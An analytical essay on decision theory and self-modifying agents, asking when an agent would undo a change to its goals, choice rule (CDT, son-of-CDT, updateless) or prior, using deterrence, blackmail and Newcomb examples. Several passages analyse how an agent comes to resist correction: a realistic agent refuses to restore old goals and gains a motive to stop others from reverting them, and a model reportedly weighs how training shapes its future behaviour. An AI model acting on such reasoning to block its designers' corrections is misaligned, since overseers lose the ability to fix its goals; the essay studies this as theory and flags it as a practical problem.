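Each column uses a different scale, so values can only be compared within a column. Before an attack, being a known retaliator scores higher in both columns. The agent gains 6 by its old goals if it changes, and would then lose 18 by its new goals if it changed back.

Suppose an attacker strikes and the agent then gets the undo option. If it restores its old goals, it will hold back, which is worth −20 by its current goals. If it keeps its new goals, it will retaliate, which is worth −10, so it refuses the option. An agent that had changed only its disposition would have accepted. The change of goals is entrenched because the only effect of reversing it is an act the agent now considers worse.

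A responsive attacker can also work this out, so the undo option does not weaken the deterrent. Unlike an agent with a mere disposition, an agent with the new goals would give up nothing before an attack to remove the option, because it does not expect to use it.

The content of the new goals entrenches a change of goals, whether or not the old goals ever recommended it. At p = 0.9, a known retaliator can expect −18 by the old goals, which is much worse than the −10 of never retaliating, so an agent with those goals should keep them. But if it swapped the two values by accident, it would then compare −9 with −20 and keep the new goals.

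### Sparing attackers who could not have been deterred

By the old standard, the drawback of the new goals is that the agent retaliates even against an attacker that no threat could have stopped. To fix this, MacIntosh refined the preference so that the agent wants to retaliate only against attackers that its readiness to retaliate would have deterred, and otherwise still wants to minimise harm.

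In the deterrence case, this means exchanging the two values for responsive attackers only. The refinement works very well if the agent can find out which type it is facing, say from a captured document showing that the attack was locked in from the start. Responsive attackers expect retaliation and stay away, while undeterrable ones attack and the agent holds back, losing 10. Its expected value by the old goals is −10p, or −2 at p = 0.2, compared with −4 for an agent that retaliates against everyone. The agent also has no grounds for restoring its old goals when an undeterrable attacker strikes, because it holds back whether it restores them or not.

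The refinement fails if the attack is the agent's only evidence. In this case, responsive attackers never misjudge the agent. If it were certain to retaliate, only undeterrable attackers would strike, so the agent would conclude from any attack that it should hold back. If it were certain to hold back, both types would strike, and four attacks in five would come from the responsive attackers it wants to punish. The agent would then prefer to retaliate, because its refined goals give retaliation an expected value of −12 and holding back −18. Whichever policy the agent starts with, an attack gives it reason to switch to the other, so the attacker has no settled intention to predict.

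MacIntosh avoids this difficulty by assuming that the attacker's type is fixed in advance and that a threat only lowers the chance of an attack. Some deterrable attackers then strike anyway, so an attack does not prove that the attacker was undeterrable. Where responsive attackers are never wrong, the agent needs a separate source of information about them that they cannot easily fake, since a responsive attacker that passed for an undeterrable one could strike without fear of a reply.

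### Three ways of scoring a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents whose goals and choices they define mathematically. The agent acts in steps. At each step t, it chooses an act in the world and also the utility function it will have at the next step, and then it receives an observation. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. What they call a realistic agent values an action a after a history h as follows:

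Q(h, a) = E[u_t(h′) + γ · V_t(h′, π_{t+1})]

Here h′ is the history after the agent has acted and received its next observation, and E is the average over the observations it might receive. V_t is the value of everything that comes later, scored by the present utility function u_t. π_{t+1} is the policy the agent will actually follow after any rewrite. A hedonistic agent instead scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy however it modifies itself.

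| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Attitude to rewriting its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have | seeks rewrites that raise its scores |
| Ignorant | the one it has now | indifferent |
| Realistic | the one it has now | avoids rewrites that would make it act worse |

Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that scores everything at 1, since this yields the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent sees no difference in value between keeping its policy and swapping it for another, so it may damage itself by accident. Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, then at every later step it actually reaches, its acts are as good by its initial utility function as those its initial policy would have chosen, whatever rewrites it has made.

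The proof of Theorem 16 works forward one step at a time. Suppose a possible successor would act worse after some observation, as judged by the initial utility function. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so handing over to that successor would lower its expected value, and it chooses one without this fault. The same reasoning applies to each later choice of successor. *Model-based Utility Functions* contains a similar earlier result, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it shows only that one of the agent's best policies leaves its goals unchanged. Theorem 16 covers all of the best policies, however the agent breaks ties. It allows harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the agent compute faster, and it does not cover how the agent would behave in situations that its own choices never bring about.

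Of the three agents, only the realistic one judges an undo option by its current goals and with a correct forecast of what it would do once restored, as the question of grounds requires. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the option because it leaves out the main effect of taking it. In the deterrence case, the hedonistic agent would also be indifferent, because it scores each outcome by the goals it would then have. Keeping the new goals and retaliating would score −10 on the new scale, and reverting and holding back would score −10 on the old one.

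In Theorem 16, Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has rewritten itself. That assumption fails in the deterrence case, because the attacker reads the agent's goals and decides from them whether to attack. A realistic agent can therefore gain by changing its goals, and the theorem does not rule this out. Once the attack has come, nobody is responding to the agent's goals any more, so the assumption holds again.

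The theorem then supports keeping the new goals. The proof does not depend on where the initial utility function came from, so if steps are counted from after the change, the initial function is the new one. A realistic agent that chooses optimally by the new function will not choose to restore goals that would make it act worse by that function. The theorem covers only changes the agent makes to itself, but the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to stop other people from restoring the old goals. In the deterrence case, preventing this after an attack is worth up to 10 to the agent on its new scale.

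The chess-playing agent shows that the strength of this motive depends on the new goals. Everitt and colleagues remark that once the agent has set its utility to 1 for every outcome, it needs only to make sure that nobody changes it back. This is true of a hedonistic agent, whose scores would fall if someone restored its interest in winning. A realistic agent scores the future at 1 whether it stays as it is or goes back to playing chess, so it has no grounds for undoing the change or for resisting its reversal. An agent whose goals favour some outcomes over others, such as the retaliator, does have grounds for resisting.

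Everitt and colleagues see a practical problem in this, because a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. A correction that contained a mistake would be just as hard to undo.

Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training shape future behaviour. The finding is relevant to whether a model would resist a change to its goals before it happens, but not to whether it would undo the change afterwards.

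### When the new goals favour going back

An agent can have reasons to give up its new goals if other people reward it for doing so. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh imagines a paternalist who worries about the agent's character and steps in after the attack. The paternalist will not let the agent retaliate, but promises to retaliate on its behalf if it comes to prefer that there be no further harm. By its new goals, the agent faces −20 if it keeps them, because the attack will then go unanswered, and −10 if it gives them up, so it should give them up. Its reason is purely instrumental, however. Without the paternalist's promise, giving up the goals would only produce an agent that will hold back, which is what it least wants. Theorem 16 does not rule out this kind of reversal, because the paternalist, like the attacker, responds to the agent's goals.

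MacIntosh holds that a preference is satisfied when the thing wanted happens, whether or not the agent still wants it by then. On this view, an agent can satisfy a preference by getting rid of it, odd as that may seem. He applies the view to a still starker case, in which someone will give you a thing you badly want if you come to want very badly not to have it. People make wills to benefit their families although they will not be around to enjoy the result. An agent with a vengeful goal can likewise aim at retaliation that it will no longer welcome when it comes.

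Having a goal can make an agent do worse by that goal, even when nobody offers it a bribe to change. MacIntosh tests whether a preference is reasonable to keep by asking whether different preferences would serve it better. In the deterrence case, the old goals fail because, by their own measure, having them is worth −10 to the agent and having the new goals is worth −4. The new goals pass because, by their own measure, an agent that has them can expect −2 before an attack and would be 18 worse off if it went back. But new goals do not always pass. MacIntosh mentions a teenager who wants acceptance and learns that he will get it only if he stops caring what others think. Suppose that he used not to care, and that his craving for approval is the result of a change. He would then satisfy the craving better by changing back, because his friends would like him for acting independently. These grounds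 for reversal are on the merits, since the benefit comes from having his old indifference and acting on it, not from a bribe.

A goal can also make it impossible to say which option is better. Schwarz's *A desire that thwarts decision theory* describes someone choosing between an apple and a banana who wants not to maximise expected utility and who also, less strongly, likes apples. If the apple were uniquely best, choosing it would go against his stronger desire, so the banana would be better. If the banana were uniquely best, choosing the apple would satisfy both desires, so the apple would be better. If they were equally good, either choice would maximise expected utility, so the apple would be better because he likes apples. Each assumption leads to a contradiction, so at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility.

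If an agent's new goals included such a desire, and that desire applied to the choice about undoing the change, the agent would run into the same contradictions with "keep" and "undo" in place of the fruit. It would have no coherent ranking of the two, so it would have no grounds to undo the change, but it could not defend keeping it either. If this were its only basic desire, then according to Schwarz all its options would arguably be equally good. It would then have no grounds to undo the change, but only because it had no grounds to prefer any option to another.

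The case for entrenchment also assumes that the change was complete. In a note to *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis considers the suggestion that implanting an intention means implanting a desire that makes it rational to carry the intention out. He replies that if this desire does not fit with the agent's other desires, carrying out the intention fulfils it but does not serve the agent's desires as a whole. MacIntosh accepts that an isolated desire would not be enough and requires the agent to revise its whole set of preferences, so that after an attack it wants retaliation more than anything else.

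Suppose the agent keeps its old goals but adds a desire for revenge that raises the value of retaliation from −20 to −14. Restraint is still worth −10. If the agent chooses by the balance of its desires, it will hold back, and the new desire will not deter anyone. If it has also acquired a tendency to act on the desire regardless, it will retaliate, but by its own present goals it would gain 4 by undoing the change. If the desire were worth 15 instead of 6, retaliation would be worth −5, and the agent would refuse to undo the change. The agent has no grounds for reversal only if the new desire is worth more than 10, which is how much worse retaliation is than restraint by the old goals.

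## The case that a new decision theory protects itself as new goals do

An agent with new goals refuses an offer to undo the change because it judges the offer by those goals. It also uses its choice rule to judge the offer, so a new choice rule might be just as hard to undo. In the deterrence case, an agent can become a retaliator by adopting an updateless rule without changing its goals. It still regards retaliation as a further loss, as does an agent that has acquired only a disposition to retaliate. But the agent with the disposition has a reason to revert because it ranks its options by what they would cause from then on, and the updateless agent no longer ranks them that way.

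### Features that self-improvement leaves alone

Yudkowsky (2016) calls a feature of a self-modifying AI a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if it could take several values and an AI with any one of them would, other things being equal, choose to keep the one it has. Goals are the standard example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the killings and objects to them now. Likewise, an AI that wants only to make paperclips prefers to keep that goal.

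An AI has a reason to fix ordinary defects, such as being unable to follow general relativity, losing to people at poker or crashing on seeing a picture of a dolphin, because they get in the way of whatever it wants. Wanting paperclips does not get in the way of anything the AI wants, so the AI will not remove that goal just because it has become more competent, even if its designers call it a bug.

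Yudkowsky thinks that priors and decision theories are like goals in this respect. His examples of decision theories are updateless decision theory and son-of-CDT, the rule that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow. Both seem reflectively consistent, though in different ways. If so, an AI with a decision theory that its designers dislike will not drift towards a better one as it improves.

An agent's choice to keep its own decision rule is no evidence that the rule is sensible. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft guide on a reference site, mentions alphabetical decision theory, which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. An alphabetical agent choosing among decision theories would keep its own, because "alphabetical" comes before "causal" and "logical".

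### Why a CDT agent gives up CDT

CDT fails the test. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) shows this with an agent that is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the agent still follows CDT after the copying, both players will defect and get 1. If it rewrites itself before the copying to cooperate with its copy, the copy inherits the rewrite and both get 2. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes the better outcome.

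Now suppose the agent misses this chance and gets another after it has been copied. Each copy can rewrite itself, but neither can cause the other to do so. A copy that follows CDT will therefore decline the rewrite, just as it would defect against a psychological twin. The agent's goals have not changed, but it can no longer influence some things that it could before. Soares and Fallenstein call this a drift in the agent's optimisation target, by which they mean its goals and its method of working out what each option would lead to.

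A CDT agent will pay to prevent the drift and later pay to let it happen. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box that visibly contains $1,000. Arbital describes a CDT agent that, before the predictor arrives, pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the $1,000. Given the chance later, the same agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away, even if it believed the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

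Some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Burgess and Joyce, who hold that an agent's advice to itself can rationally change over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. On either view, a CDT agent that expects such problems has a substantive reason to replace its rule. If any choice rule protects itself as goals do, it must be one that such an agent adopts in place of CDT.

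### What a CDT agent turns itself into

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t should become an agent that always does what would have looked best by causal reasoning from t. Ordinary CDT instead reasons from the time of each new choice.

Arbital illustrates this with an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. The rewritten agent takes only one box if the predictor used an 8am scan of its brain, but takes both if the scan is from 6am. The predictor may be equally well informed in both cases, since it can work out from the 6am scan how the agent will rewrite itself. The agent treats the two cases differently because at 7am it could still affect the 8am scan, but not the 6am one.

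An agent that follows a logical decision theory, a family that includes the updateless theories, chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Son-of-CDT is usually described as following a logical decision theory for correlations formed after the change and CDT for correlations formed before it. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, had already called the result "a crippled and inelegant form" of his own theory.

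This description is informal and open to challenge. A CDT agent cares about results, and agents with a full logical decision theory do better around predictors. The CDT agent should therefore install the full theory if predictors will look at the new agent, because installing it then causes better predictions. But the usual description already covers this case, since the correlations with those predictors form after the change. If the predictor has only the 6am scan, installing the full theory doesn't change the prediction and leads the agent to give up $1,000.

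The date is also only a rough guide to whether the rewrite is among the causes of the prediction, which is what matters to a CDT agent. A predictor might start work after 7am from an old copy of the agent's code, or be too far away for any effect of the rewrite to reach it in time. The usual description assumes that other agents respond to how the agent behaves and not to how it reaches its decisions. If the agent expected large rewards for following alphabetical decision theory, it would adopt that instead.

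Another complication is that the agent may not know which instance of itself it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent in Newcomb's problem that thinks it may be a simulation run by the predictor. If it is, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, leaving the $1,000 is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking it, even under CDT. Such an agent would believe it can influence some predictions that the usual description treats as settled.

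Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make the policy that looks best in advance acceptable to a CDT agent, provided that the predictions vary smoothly with the agent's policy. When the predictions change abruptly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs about which instance one is will make that policy acceptable. Cooper and colleagues judge what looks best in advance as an evidential decision theorist would. By CDT's own standards, the best advance policy depends on when the agent chooses it. If the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes at any time after birth.

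### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail problem to show that son-of-CDT keeps one of CDT's weaknesses. It involves a wealthy AI agent and an honest researcher who is very good at predicting such agents:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent learns of this and gets a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will rewrite itself and whether it would give in to blackmail.
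4. If confident that the agent will pay, the researcher releases a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent hands over $100 million.

The agent would do best to install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. The researcher could tell from the original code that the agent would do this, and would not release the virus.

A CDT agent declines the patch. It reasons that the forecast depends on its original code, so nothing it does now can alter the forecast. If the researcher's model of the agent installs the patch, no virus will come, and the agent's own choice will make no difference. If the model declines the patch, the virus will come, and having the patch will raise the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. An agent that is sure the model declines will pay up to $49 million to avoid having the patch installed. The researcher foresees this and releases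 the virus.

If a son-of-CDT agent changed after the researcher obtained the code, it reasons in the same way, so it too will reject the patch and pay the blackmailer. It rejects the patch because it judges that the patch would make its choices worse. To install the patch, an agent has to assume that the researcher's model will reach the same conclusion it does.

That assumption is separate from planning without updating. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that picks whole policies in advance but still judges them by what they cause. It resists ordinary blackmail, in which the researcher doesn't have the agent's code until after the agent has settled on its policy, but it pays in the retro version, in which the researcher already has the code. Below, a "fully updateless" agent is one that plans from its prior and also treats its policy as determining every accurate prediction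 of what it does, however early the prediction is made.

The possibility of being a simulation matters here too. Suppose a CDT agent gives probability c to being the researcher's model of it, and still wants the real agent to keep its money. The case least favourable to the patch is the one where the other instance does not install it. Installing the patch then saves $100 million with probability c and costs $50 million with probability 1 − c, so the agent should install it if c is above 1/3.

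### Each rule refuses the other

In the original deterrence case, every responsive attacker makes its forecast after any rewrite, and one attacker in five is undeterrable. Suppose an agent is attacked and then gets the option to restore CDT. An agent with only a disposition to retaliate would accept, to avoid the further loss. A fully updateless agent compares policies from its prior. It values a policy of accepting at −10, because that policy would make it a known non-retaliator, and a policy of refusing at −4, so it refuses and retaliates.

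Comparing the updateless rule with CDT is a weak test, though, because a CDT agent would also have given up CDT before the attack. Yudkowsky's claim requires two rules such that an agent following either one would, by that rule's standards, keep it and reject the other. To compare the updateless rule with son-of-CDT, suppose one attacker in five is undeterrable, as before. Two in five are responsive and make their forecast before the agent changes its rule. The other two are responsive and make their forecast afterwards. The agent can tell whether an attacker made an early forecast but learns nothing else about it. All the forecasts are correct, including those about any later change of rule.

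The updateless agent retaliates against everyone. Both kinds of responsive attacker foresee this and stay away, so its only losses come from undeterrable attackers, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 × −20 = −4.

The son-of-CDT agent treats early forecasts as settled, so it sees no point in retaliating against the attackers that made them. These attackers expect restraint and strike, which contributes 0.4 × −10 = −4 to the agent's total. The agent retaliates against the others. Only a third of them cannot be deterred, so from the time of the change retaliating is worth −4, whereas holding back would be worth −6. The agent's total across both groups is −8.

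Each agent would refuse to adopt the other's rule. The updateless agent expects −8 if it becomes a son-of-CDT agent and −4 if it stays as it is. The son-of-CDT agent reasons that the early forecasters have already concluded that it will hold back, and that they will strike no matter what it does now. If it became updateless, it would retaliate against them, adding 0.4 × −20 = −8 to the −4 from undeterrable attackers. It therefore expects −12 if it changes and −8 if it does not.

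| Rule the agent would have | Value according to the updateless agent | Value according to the son-of-CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless | −4 | −12 |
| Son-of-CDT | −8 | −8 |
| CDT | −10 | −10 |

The two agents have the same goals, with the same numerical values for outcomes, and they agree on what CDT and son-of-CDT are worth. They disagree only about how the early forecasters respond to an agent that becomes updateless. The updateless agent counts these attackers as staying away, at no loss, while the son-of-CDT agent counts them as attacking and suffering retaliation, at a loss of 20. Early forecasters make up 0.4 of all attackers, so the son-of-CDT agent values becoming updateless at −12, which is 8 lower than the updateless agent's −4.

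Being attacked does not lead the son-of-CDT agent to become updateless. If the attacker made an early forecast, the change would turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 20. Otherwise, the agent will retaliate under either rule.

How strongly each agent refuses the other's rule depends on how common early forecasts are. If a share e of the attackers are early forecasters and the undeterrable share stays at 0.2, each agent expects to lose 10e by taking the other's rule, for e below 0.6. At e = 0.4 the loss is 4, and at e = 0 it disappears. So the choice rule protects itself as new goals do, but in a narrower range of situations, because agents with different goals can disagree about almost any choice, while these two disagree only when something has already responded to what they will do.

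### What the shared goals still offer

Since both agents want the same things, a large enough reward or penalty will get either of them to switch decision theories. Arbital describes an alien that hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer regardless of what they choose. A comment on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* points out that one can construct a world like this for any decision theory. In the deterrence case, an inspector who fined the agent more than 4 just for being updateless would give it a reason to become a son-of-CDT agent. The same fine for being son-of-CDT would give a son-of-CDT agent a reason to become updateless, provided that the fine depended on the rule the agent had from now on. If the fine depended on an old copy of its code, the son-of-CDT agent would consider the matter settled and have no reason to switch. These reasons to switch are instrumental,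 because the fine doesn't depend on how the agent would act under the other rule.

An example from the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is harder to classify. You submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run Yudkowsky's timeless theory. They can read your program's code but can't tell whether they are playing against it or against another of their own kind. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If you submit a CDT program, each timeless program calculates that cooperating will bring 5 against its own kind and 0 against yours, an average of 2.5, while defecting will bring 1. The timeless programs therefore cooperate, and your program defects and gets 6, whereas a program running the timeless theory would have got 5.

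An agent that followed the timeless theory and had to play this game would therefore want to become a CDT agent, at least while playing. Its reasons seem to concern the merits of CDT, since nobody is bribing it to switch and it gains by defecting as a CDT agent does. Yudkowsky replied that the example falls outside the class of problems for which he had claimed reflective consistency. The other players respond both to a program's choice and to how that choice depends on theirs. An agent that follows a decision rule will therefore approve of the rule only in some kinds of environment, even when nobody is trying to punish the agent for following it.

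Where the two rules give the same advice, the agent has no reason to prefer either. If all the forecasts in the deterrence case come after the change, an updateless agent and a son-of-CDT agent both retaliate and both expect −4. Either would accept the other's rule for a trivial benefit, such as shorter code. Soares and Fallenstein note that anyone who holds the agent's original code can place it in a problem that began before the change, so old predictions may continue to matter and the rules may not converge in practice.

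A third possible ground for undoing the change is that it rested on a factual mistake. Suppose an agent becomes updateless because it thinks attackers can read its code, then discovers that they only guess. It does not need to undo the change, because the best policy judged from its prior already has it hold back if it discovers this.

Updateless agents respond to evidence when responding is the better policy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin's bias is unknown and the agent watches some practice tosses. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails, depending on its forecast of whether the agent would pay on heads. If the forecast concerns only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay when the probability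 of heads is below 10/11. If the forecast averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

The updateless agent has no similar way to correct a mistake about which rule to adopt. Suppose a CDT agent makes itself fully updateless because it believes no forecasts have been made yet, and then learns that two fifths of the attackers had already made theirs. By CDT's standards at the time of the change, it should have become a son-of-CDT agent, with an expected value of −8 instead of −12. But the mistake was lucky by its present standards, because it now expects −4 instead of −8. It will keep the rule for the same reason that an agent keeps goals it acquired by accident.

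### Which rule does worse?

A son-of-CDT agent could look at how other agents have done. In the deterrence case with early forecasts, updateless agents lose 4 on average and son-of-CDT agents lose 8. This record may seem to give any agent with these goals a reason to change.

Arbital quotes Joyce's answer to the same thought about Newcomb's problem. Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets no million, while Irene refuses the $1,000 and gets the million. Rachel can admit that she would have been better off as the type who refuses, and still think that taking the $1,000 is right whatever type she is. She envies Irene's options but not her choice. The son-of-CDT agent can likewise accept the record and say that updateless agents meet early forecasters who expect retaliation, while the early forecasters it will meet expect restraint.

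This reply is odd, because if the son-of-CDT agent did become updateless, accurate early forecasters would have foreseen it and stayed away, and the agent would find that −12 had been the wrong figure. Arbital objects to CDT because the value a CDT agent calculates for an act can be wrong in the world where it performs that act. A causal decision theorist can answer that the figure gives the result of converting when the forecast is that the agent will not convert, which is the forecast the agent believes was made. It was never meant to predict how agents that convert fare. The two agents could agree on every statistic and still disagree about which comparison should guide the choice.

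Which rule does best depends on the moment from which the rules are scored. The updateless rule does best from before any forecast, son-of-CDT does best from just after the early forecasts, and any rule that holds back does best from just after an attack. An agent that concludes "my rule does worse" has therefore already picked a moment, and picking that moment is a large part of what its choice rule does.

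Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue more generally that performance cannot settle which norms of rationality to adopt. Past success is evidence about the future only if its causes will still operate, and an agent needs further principles to decide whether they will. An intuition that some response to blackmail "wins" is not an objective measure of performance either. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes success more seriously but argues that the money evidential decision theorists win in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise.

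Arbital defends logical decision theories on the ground that they do well on a wider class of fair problems, but what counts as fair varies with the theory. For a causal decision theorist, a problem is fair if results depend only on the agent's physical act. A logical decision theorist also allows results to depend on how the agent would behave in other situations, and so on predictions of its behaviour. The wider class will not impress a son-of-CDT agent, which regards the additional problems as cases where someone has already rewarded or penalised it. Arbital also concedes that logical decision theories do not have the advantage in every case. In one exception, someone would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if a logical decision theorist were going to pick up a certain $20 bill. A CDT agent can pick up the bill safely and will see nothing unfair in the problem.

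A critic might add that son-of-CDT is inelegant because it gives special importance to the moment when the agent happened to gain control of its own code. That is a reasonable complaint from someone choosing a theory of rationality, but a son-of-CDT agent deciding whether to keep its rule will act on the complaint only if elegance serves its goals.

### Proofs that updateless agents keep their rule

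The arithmetic above covers a single case. Demski and colleagues try to prove a general result about updateless agents, in what they describe as mathematical sketches. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. CDT, for example, does not tile.

Their first theorem shows that an updateless agent that selects a whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that includes rewriting itself, provided that results depend only on outward behaviour, a condition they call Policy Fairness. For any policy with a rewrite, another produces the same outward behaviour without one, so the two are equally good. In the deterrence case, restoring CDT after an attack amounts to holding back, and an agent that thought this the better policy could hold back without rewriting itself.

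Policy Fairness allows attackers that predict what the agent will do. In this respect the theorem goes further than the one Everitt and colleagues proved about goals, which assumed that an agent's observations do not depend on how it has rewritten itself. Policy Fairness does rule out penalties for being updateless. No such theorem could hold without some condition like this, because the environment might penalize agents for keeping their rule.

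Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result because one calculation fixes everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust or distrust. Real agents have to decide what to do as they go, and a useful theorem would show that an agent can trust its later self without knowing exactly what that self will do.

The early version of updateless decision theory, which scores one response at a time, comes closer to this, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the choice between $10 and $20 after a coin toss. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself, so the second theorem assumes that no such problems arise. Demski and colleagues admit that this comes close to assuming what they want to prove.

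A third theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. The agent knows what procedure it will use later, but not what the procedure will select. Each rewrite changes the agent's response to just one observation and cannot force further rewrites. A rewrite is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way without one. The agent's choices must also fit together, in a weaker sense than before. The agent must also value its own later choice at least as highly as the best option available then. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They regard this last assumption as a serious weakness and the limits on rewriting as severe.

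Within these limits, the theorems support the claim that an updateless agent has no reason on the merits to abandon its rule, but they do not show that only updateless agents are stable in this way. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, values tiling as a test because it rules out most existing decision theories. Son-of-CDT also appears to pass, at least for problems in which other agents respond only to behaviour, so the test cannot decide between it and updateless decision theory.

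The theorems also assume that the agent can easily reason about its own expected values. An agent with limited computing power starts with almost arbitrary beliefs about calculations it has not yet done. If it always planned from those beliefs, it would commit itself to bad early guesses. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage, but they have not found the conditions under which it would do so.

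## Changing the prior: why it matters whether the agent updates

Yudkowsky lists priors, along with goals and decision theories, among the features that a self-modifying AI would choose to keep. How much this matters for priors depends on whether the agent updates on its observations. Once an updating agent has seen evidence, its probabilities may depend little on its prior, so the effect of changing the prior can fade. An updateless agent keeps planning from the prior itself, so the effect can last.

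### Why an agent approves of its own prior

An agent has to use the beliefs it already has to estimate which beliefs are accurate. Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader has to trust one before the rankings help. A prior, together with a rule for updating it, is a method of forming beliefs from evidence. Lewis calls such a method immodest if someone using it would estimate that it is at least as accurate as any rival. Someone who wants accuracy and estimates, using their current method, that a rival is more accurate should switch to the rival, so they can keep trusting a method only if it is immodest.

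However, immodesty gives little reason to trust a method. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who wanted to know whether crystal-gazing was reliable, so she looked into her crystal ball and saw the answer "Yes".

Whether a probability is immodest depends on how one measures accuracy. BSPS's *Accuracy and Calibration* calls a scoring rule strictly proper if it varies continuously with the probability and everyone expects their own probability to score best by it. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) treats strict propriety as the most important property of an accuracy measure in arguments that derive norms of belief from accuracy.

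Squared error is a standard example. In the deterrence case, an agent that gives the undeterrable attacker a probability of 0.8 expects an error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 from its own number and 0.52 from the number 0.2. An agent at 0.2 expects the reverse, so neither would swap numbers. If they measured error by plain distance, the agent at 0.8 would expect an error of 0.32 from its own number but only 0.2 from being certain, and would have a reason to move to 1.

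The same holds for choices, whatever the measure of accuracy. An agent that restores its old prior will choose its acts by the old probabilities. Judged by its present probabilities, those acts can be no better than the ones it would choose now. As long as nobody responds to the agent's beliefs or policy, it has no reason on the merits to go back to a prior it can remember.

An agent that has forgotten its old prior may have good reason to take the undo option. Suppose the old number summarised records that the agent has since lost. Restoring it would recover some of that information. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain can expect tomorrow's forecast to be more accurate than their own estimate, because they don't yet know what it will be. If the agent already knows that the old number was 0.2, it can take that fact into account without restoring anything.

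### What evidence does to a rewritten prior

Two updating agents start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 that the attacker is undeterrable, or odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. Both then receive the same intelligence reports, each three times as likely if the attacker is undeterrable as if it is responsive, so each report triples both agents' odds. After one report their probabilities are 0.43 and 0.92, and after five they are 0.984 and 0.999. Their odds still differ by a factor of 16, but their expectations are nearly the same.

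Blackwell and Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Two agents start with priors P and Q over an endless stream of observations, and both condition on what they see. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, if Q gives probability zero to every event that P gives probability zero, then the agents' probabilities for the whole future merge, with probability 1 according to Q. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) measures the remaining disagreement by the largest gap between the probabilities that the agents give to any one event, and merging means that this gap shrinks towards zero.

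If Q is the old prior and P the new one, the condition means that the rewrite has not ruled out anything the old agent thought possible. The old agent can then be certain that its rewritten self will eventually make nearly the same predictions as it would have made without the rewrite. If the old prior also ruled out nothing that the new one allows, the rewritten agent is certain of this too.

The result puts no limit on how long this takes, and it fails if the rewrite gives probability zero to a hypothesis that might be true. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, point out that no prior can include every possible truth, and that a standard Bayesian agent will always give probability zero to a hypothesis its prior left out. In the deterrence case, if the rewrite set p to 1, no report that the attacker was responsive could change the agent's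 mind. If it set p to 0, the agent would give probability zero to an attack on a known retaliator, and if one happened, Bayes's rule would require dividing zero by zero.

Between those extremes, a single attack is enough to correct a known retaliator. An undeterrable attacker is certain to strike it and a responsive one is certain not to, so after an attack the probability that the attacker is undeterrable is

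p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0) = 1

whether p was 0.2 or 0.8. Both agents now agree about the attacker, and an updating CDT agent holds back in either case if it is free to. Its prior mattered only earlier, when it was deciding whether to bind itself to retaliate. At 0.2 this was worth doing. At 0.8 it was not, because a known retaliator could expect −16, against −10 for an agent that never retaliates.

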